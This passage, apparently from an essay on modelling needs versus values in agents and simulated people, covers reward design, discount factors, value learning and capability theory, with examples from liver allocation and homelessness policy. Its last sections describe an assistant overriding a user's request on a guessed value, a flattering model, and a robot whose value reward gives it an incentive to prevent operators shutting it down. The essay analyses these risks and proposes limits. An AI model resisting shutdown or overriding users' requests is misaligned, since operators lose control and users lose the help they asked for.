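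With a single reward, one day of need always counted as much as 1.6 days of benefit. LORI instead ranked need first and benefit second. When the difference in need was under 60 days, need and benefit could still be traded at an almost constant rate. Above 65 days, according to Hüyük and colleagues, no difference in benefit could outweigh the difference in need.

The published numbers support a weaker claim. The first reward is 0.0139 per day of need plus 0.0001 per day of benefit, with a threshold of 0.8944. Dividing the threshold by 0.0139 gives 64 days, at which point the needier patient has only an even chance. The chances below, calculated from the fitted formulas, are for a needier patient competing with one who would benefit more.

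| Difference in need | Difference in benefit | Needier patient preferred, LORI | Needier patient preferred, single reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 days | 200 days | 50% | 30% |
| 130 days | 200 days | 71% | 52% |
| 65 days | 1,000 days | 48% | Under 0.1% |
| 130 days | 1,000 days | 69% | 0.1% |

Raising the benefit from 200 to 1,000 days barely changes LORI's figures, so the model does prioritize need. But at a difference of 130 days, the less needy patient still gets the liver about three times in ten. Hüyük and colleagues write that a large enough difference guarantees the needier patient the liver, but that claim is too strong for a model with this much randomness.

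The ranking is believable because it matches how the American system works. The system offers each liver to patients according to a score of how sick they are. Clinicians can then turn an offer down and wait for a liver that would suit their patient better. Need is therefore considered first and benefit second, and LORI recovered that order without being given it.

It is less clear that the method would work on a person's own needs and values. Hüyük and colleagues gave LORI ready-made measurements of need and benefit, so it had to find only their weights, order and thresholds. The preferences belonged to an institution with written rules, and the need was the patient's, not the decision-maker's. The method also has no discount factors, so even if it suggested that somebody puts values before needs, it could not show how far ahead they look on either.

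### Learning what somebody values

Other researchers study what a value means in a particular setting as well as how much weight it gets. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) begin with a list of names for the relevant values. Their method first learns a *grounding*, which scores situations and actions on each value. It then learns a *value system* for each agent, which is a set of weights on those scores. The method learns from demonstrations of behaviour and from comparisons between sequences of actions.

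They tested it in two simulations, a firefighting scenario and a choice of routes on a road network modelled on Shanghai's. In the firefighting scenario, the grounding was the harder part to learn. In the route simulation, the difficulty came from correlated values. If the fastest route is usually also the cheapest, a driver who takes it could care about either. Needs and values are often correlated too, as they are for the sick person who sees a doctor, and a person may face few choices where the two conflict.

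Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge that, more generally, many different rewards can explain the same behaviour, which is a problem for *inverse reinforcement learning* (inferring a reward from behaviour). Researchers deal with this by adding assumptions, for example that the person acts optimally or makes errors of a certain kind. Preference-based methods usually also take the horizon or discount factor (γ) as given. If the assumed γ is higher than the person's real one, the method has to account for their impatience some other way, and may infer that they care little about anything distant.

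Their method also assumes that values are the main guide to the agents' behaviour. This is fine for simulated drivers. But if the method were applied to someone who steals bread after two days without food, it would infer that the person gives little weight to honesty, because it cannot attribute the theft to hunger. A separate need signal would avoid that mistake, but only if the researcher could tell how hungry the person was.

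The weights also apply to a sum of needs and values, so weights that fit someone's ordinary days may wrongly predict that they would steal in an emergency.

### Asking people

It would be simpler to ask people what they value. Schwartz's surveys do this on a large scale, and the Barcelona group plans to rely on surveys too. People's answers can settle questions that their choices leave open. If the person who took the bed says that registering matters a lot to them, a weak value becomes a less likely explanation for their choice, and distrust of the office a more likely one. The researcher can also ask about that distrust.

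Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues point out that estimating value systems from surveys takes intensive human work, so it is hard to do for many people or many situations. Surveys also compare values with each other rather than with needs. Rating honesty at 7 and pleasure at 3 ranks honesty above pleasure, but doesn't show how cold a night would have to be before the person set honesty aside. A need weight, a slack or a floor expresses that trade-off, which could be very different for two people with identical survey answers.

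A bigger worry is that people's answers may depend on when they give them. If Maslow was right that a starving man sees freedom as useless, a survey taken in a food queue will understate how much he values it. The discount factor can change too. Heroin addicts discount both money and heroin more steeply while they crave the drug than just after treatment. A researcher who measured patience in people under severe pressure could therefore record a low γ_l that was really caused by an urgent need, and then count that need again in the need signal.

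Measuring needs and values separately, and more than once, would help tell them apart. Hours without food or sleep give a rough measure of urgency that doesn't depend on anyone's choices. A survey of values is most useful when the person is fed and rested, and repeating it when they are hungry or tired would show how much their answers change. Researchers can then use the person's choices to estimate the rest of the model, mainly the discount factors and the aggregation rule. But someone who has been homeless for years may never be fed and rested when they take the survey, and their values are the most important ones to get right in a simulation of homelessness policy.

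## Should values prevail over needs?

A researcher who could measure a person's needs and values perfectly would still have to decide what to do when they conflict. Aguilera and colleagues assume that values prevail. Other writers put needs first or refuse to rank the two. They disagree less than they seem to, because some describe how people behave and others describe what people owe each other.

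### Who ranks what

Aguilera and colleagues treat values as prevailing over needs because they expect this to make their simulated people behave more realistically. Dignum's pandemic simulation also describes behaviour, but in it needs drive each choice and values only adjust how much each need counts. Readers who put basic needs first usually cite Maslow, who was also describing what motivates people.

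The moral version of "needs first" comes from philosophers and policymakers. According to *Needs in Moral and Political Philosophy*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person's need is always a strong reason to help them. An approach based on basic needs dominated work on global poverty in the 1970s and early 1980s, before the capability approach displaced it. But a person's need is a reason for *other people* to act, so a city that can afford either shelter beds or a concert hall should probably pay for the beds. It doesn't follow that someone offered a bed should put it before their own values.

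The capability approach has no universal ranking of capabilities. In *Creating Capabilities*, Nussbaum (2011) argues that her ten central capabilities differ in kind, so a government can't make up for a lack of one by supplying more of another. In an earlier article, *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements*, Nussbaum (2003) allows that governments may have to set priorities temporarily, but holds that a society that neglects one capability to promote the others still treats its citizens unjustly. Sen has declined to endorse any fixed list, apparently out of respect for democratic deliberation.

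Sen allows for people putting their values above their own welfare. *The Capability Approach*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of somebody who abandons a promising career to fight for global justice in dangerous places, without a steady income. This person is worse off, but Sen values the freedom to make such a choice, which he calls agency freedom and distinguishes from the freedom to achieve well-being.

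In the Barcelona proposal, Aguilera and colleagues reject Maslow's hierarchy because it is a universal ranking, but their own assumption that values always prevail over needs is also a universal ranking. They could reply that they are ranking motives rather than entitlements, and that the assumption is provisional. That seems fair, but the assumption then needs evidence about behaviour, and they offer only one example.

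### Is security a value or a need?

One example is a person who avoids social services despite urgently wanting shelter. Aguilera and colleagues class shelter as a need and security as a value, so this person puts a value before a need.

But security is at least as easy to class as a need. Maslow put safety second on his list of needs. Nussbaum's list includes adequate shelter and protection from violent assault. Len Doyal and Ian Gough's very influential account of needs includes protective housing and physical security among the things everyone needs. If the person is afraid of being attacked in the shelter, the conflict is between two needs and may not involve values at all.

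The example can't settle the question because both rules predict that the person will refuse the bed. Suppose the warmth of the bed is worth 10 on the need signal, and the fear of assault takes away 12. The bed then has a Q_s of −2 and staying outside has a Q_s of 0, so the person will stay outside even if needs have strict priority.

If fear of assault explains the refusal, a lockable room should bring the person in, but it won't help if the person dislikes depending on the authorities. A better example for the proposal would therefore be somebody who refuses a safe, warm bed because accepting it means living by someone else's rules. That motive fits self-direction, one of Schwartz's ten values, and isn't obviously a need.

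The person may also not be choosing between motives. Nussbaum repeats Sen's example of two people who aren't eating, one fasting and the other starving. Only the person fasting could choose to eat. Somebody who sleeps outside because the shelter turned them away last week is like the starving person. A modeller who records that night as values prevailing over needs has mistaken a lack of options for a preference.

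Long deprivation can also change people's preferences. Nussbaum and Sen warn about *adaptive preferences*, which people form by adjusting what they want to what they can get. Someone the authorities have turned away ten times may come to value managing without their help. If a survey records this as a value and the model gives values strict priority over needs, the simulated person will refuse help even after the city removes the barrier that produced the preference.

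### Grave needs and urgent needs

The philosophical case for putting needs first doesn't transfer easily to a short-term need signal. The philosopher David Wiggins separates the *gravity* of a need (how bad the harm would be if it went unmet) from its *urgency* (how soon somebody has to act to prevent the harm). In his account, the needs that matter morally are vital needs, which are grave, hard to change and hard to satisfy with a substitute.

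The need for food after a missed lunch is urgent but not very serious, while the need to treat a chronic illness can be serious for years before it becomes urgent. An agent that prioritized a short-horizon need signal would therefore often put the wrong need first.

Colton (2023) supports a similar view in *To Have a Need*, arguing that you need something when the expected quality of your life depends on it in a certain way. In Colton's examples, needing a friend, a toothbrush or the rent money matters, while needing a match to light a cigarette does not. A smoker may well want the match more than a toothbrush at that moment, but the importance of a need depends on its effect on a life, which an agent can take into account only with a long horizon.

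Anyone who believes that vital needs come first has a reason to raise γ_s or to keep a separate long-term signal for health, but not to let the most pressing motive determine the agent's action.

### Could the value signal do the work alone?

A more radical argument is that the agent doesn't require a separate signal for needs. An agent that dies can't act on its values, so one that looks far enough ahead will eat, sleep and find shelter for the sake of those values.

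A simple calculation supports much of this. If a person's values bring a reward of 1 at every step while they are alive, with a discount factor of γ_l = 0.99, their return is 100 when they are safe. If they instead have a 10 per cent chance of dying at each step, each later reward is also multiplied by the chance of surviving to receive it, so the effective discount factor is 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.891 and the return drops to about 9.2. Escaping the danger therefore raises the return from values by almost 91, without any reward for food or warmth.

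Danger also shortens the agent's effective horizon from 100 steps to about nine, so a reward of 100 that is ten steps away is worth 32 instead of 90. An agent in danger will look short-sighted, even though its values and its γ_l haven't changed. This is one more reason to be careful about inferring impatience from the choices of people who live on the street.

In the running example, the registration appointment scores 9 on values and the bed scores 2. Suppose those figures leave out the danger of the cold, and the rest of the person's life is worth 99 on the value signal. A 10 per cent risk of freezing to death lowers the appointment's score by 9.9, which puts it below the bed's. A 1 per cent risk lowers it by only about 1, so the appointment stays ahead. The far-sighted agent therefore avoids a serious risk of death but still accepts a miserable night, because misery with no later consequences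 doesn't reduce what it can achieve.

The argument fails for people because a dying patient in pain needs relief, even though relief won't help them complete any project. The designer could add freedom from pain to the patient's values, but that would only move the need into the value signal, where it would have the wrong discount factor and wouldn't grow as it goes unmet.

Philosophers have had much the same dispute. The political theorist Brian Barry argued in 1965 that to need something is always to need it *for* something, so only the ends matter and needs deserve no special account. Wiggins replied that this is true of some needs but not all. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it makes sense to ask what Mary needs a hat for, but it would be bizarre to ask why a baby needs a clean nappy, because avoiding harm is already part of what we mean by that kind of need.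 Wiggins seems right about people and other creatures that can suffer.

The argument also depends on the agent planning well. Suppose an agent starves after 20 steps without food but plans only ten steps ahead. At step 5 it passes a kitchen and doesn't stop, because its plan ends at step 15, before it would starve. At step 10, starvation appears in its plans for the first time, but by then the kitchen has closed. A reward for relieving hunger would have made the agent eat at step 5. Learning from experience doesn't solve the problem either, because the agent would have to starve before learning that food matters.

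A need signal can therefore be useful to a limited agent even if needs are only a means, but it should take a different form. Potential-based shaping suits this case because it leaves the best strategy unchanged, which is also why it couldn't represent a homeless person's distrust of social services. If the agent scores a state higher when it is well fed, a ten-step plan gets credit for ending well fed. The signal helps the agent find plans that serve its values, and it can't make a perfect planner choose food over those values. It also avoids counting the bed twice, once for keeping the person alive and once because survival serves their values.

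### A minimum for both

If needs and values both matter in themselves, strict priority for either is hard to defend. An alternative is to set a floor for each. With both floors at 5, the running example gives the following results.

| Action | Q_s (needs) | Q_l (values) | Meets both floors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take a bed now | 10 | 2 | No, too low on values |
| Attend a registration appointment | 1 | 9 | No, too low on needs |
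| File the papers, then queue for a bed | 6 | 8 | Yes |
| Steal | 12 | −20 | No, too low on values |

Only one action is left, and most people would probably recommend it. Nussbaum's account of justice similarly requires that everyone reach an ample threshold in all ten capabilities, and a surplus in one doesn't make up for a shortfall in another.

The rule still needs a way to choose when several actions pass. With floors of 2, both the bed and filing pass. The agent takes the bed if it ranks them by need and files if it ranks them by value, so the question of priority remains, though the choice matters much less. When no action passes, as with floors of 7, the agent could choose the one with the smallest shortfall, which is filing, since it misses the need floor by 1. This works only if a point means roughly the same on both signals.

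A bigger problem is that the need floor applies to the amount of relief an action brings, which grows with urgency. If a cold spell multiplies every need return by five, the appointment's Q_s rises from 1 to 5 and the appointment passes the floor, even though the person may now spend a much colder night outside. It would be better to set the floor on the person's condition, for example how warm they have to be by morning. Nussbaum's thresholds work this way, since they concern what a person is able to do and be.

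A single floor for all needs combined may also not be enough. A warm but dangerous shelter could score above 5 in total because the warmth compensates for the danger. Separate floors for warmth and safety would rule that shelter out, but each additional floor makes it more likely that no action meets them all.

Nussbaum's thresholds also apply to what people *can* do, whereas the rule above applies to what they do. Under the rule, a person on a religious fast would have to eat as soon as their nourishment fell below the floor. Nussbaum would accept the fast as long as food was available. So the two-floor rule is easier to defend as a test of a policy than as a command to a person. A policy would pass if everyone had at least one action that met both floors.

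Suppose the office stops accepting papers in the late afternoon. The person can still meet the need floor by taking the bed or the value floor by attending the appointment, but not both. Researchers who checked the two floors separately would find both attainable and miss the problem. *The Capability Approach* makes the same point with a poor single parent who can either hold a job that feeds the family or stay at home to care for the children. The parent can't do both, so a basic need goes unmet whichever they choose. Childcare would help this parent much more than ranking their motives would.

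### Simulated people

In a simulation, the right priority is the one that matches what people do, and it may differ from person to person. Strict priority for values predicts fairly clearly that a cold spell won't change how many people refuse a bed, if the danger to their lives and shelter conditions stay the same. If many people who refused in October accept in January, a weighted sum or a rule with some slack probably describes them better. Cities often open extra shelters when it gets cold, so a researcher would have to compare nights with similar beds on offer.

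A wrong answer could do harm. If the model attributes refusals to values when people are actually afraid of the shelters, it will predict that safer shelters make no difference, and the city may decide not to pay for them.

### Assistants

An assistant that puts values before needs can easily become paternalistic. Suppose a user asks where they can sleep tonight, and the assistant directs them to the registration office because it has inferred that they care about their long-term health. The assistant has overridden a clear request because of a guess that may be wrong.

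Putting needs first has the same fault. The philosopher James Griffin imagined a group of scholars who would rather have a library extension than exercise equipment. The equipment serves a need, their health, while the extension serves only a wish. Griffin thought it would be odd to say that others must provide the equipment when the scholars want it less. An assistant that kept suggesting lunch to somebody who was fasting would make the same mistake.

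Defenders of needs reply that helping people meet their needs doesn't have to mean deciding for them, since those people can help define the needs and can accept or decline what is offered. Nussbaum similarly distinguishes promoting health from promoting the *ability* to be healthy, and favours the second because it respects how people choose to live. An assistant would therefore answer the question about tonight's bed, then mention that filing the papers first would leave some chance of a bed as well, and let the user supply the aggregation rule.

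Deferring to people's choices has limits. Adaptive preferences are one, and Nussbaum also treats children differently, since compulsory schooling prepares them to choose as adults. Another danger is that an assistant will give people whatever pleases them at the moment, as the flattering version of GPT-4o illustrated. But an assistant can disagree with users and warn them about the consequences without taking the decision away from them. If a user has asked in advance to be held to a plan, such as avoiding gambling, a firmer refusal is easier to justify because it enforces the user's own rule.

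### A machine's own upkeep

Barry's view of needs is right for a delivery robot. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a Ferrari that "needs" new leather seats as a case where the word carries no moral weight. A robot's need to charge is similar, so its values should prevail whenever they conflict with its needs. On ordinary days, it is sensible for the robot to keep at least, say, 15 per cent of its battery for getting back to the charger, but it should use that reserve, and strand itself if necessary, to deliver medicine that somebody urgently needs.

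By the redundancy argument, a machine without a need signal can still have an incentive to preserve itself. Suppose the robot receives a reward of 1 per step from its deliveries at γ_l = 0.99, and there is a 10 per cent chance at each step that its operators will switch it off for good. Preventing the shutdown is then worth 91 points, the same as escaping from mortal danger was to the person. This incentive comes entirely from the value signal, so giving values strict priority doesn't remove it, and a longer horizon makes it stronger.

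A need signal is easier to limit, because the relief from charging can't exceed the current drive to charge. The designer can also choose not to include avoiding shutdown among the agent's needs. The value signal requires a separate restriction, such as a rule that allows no interference with the operators.
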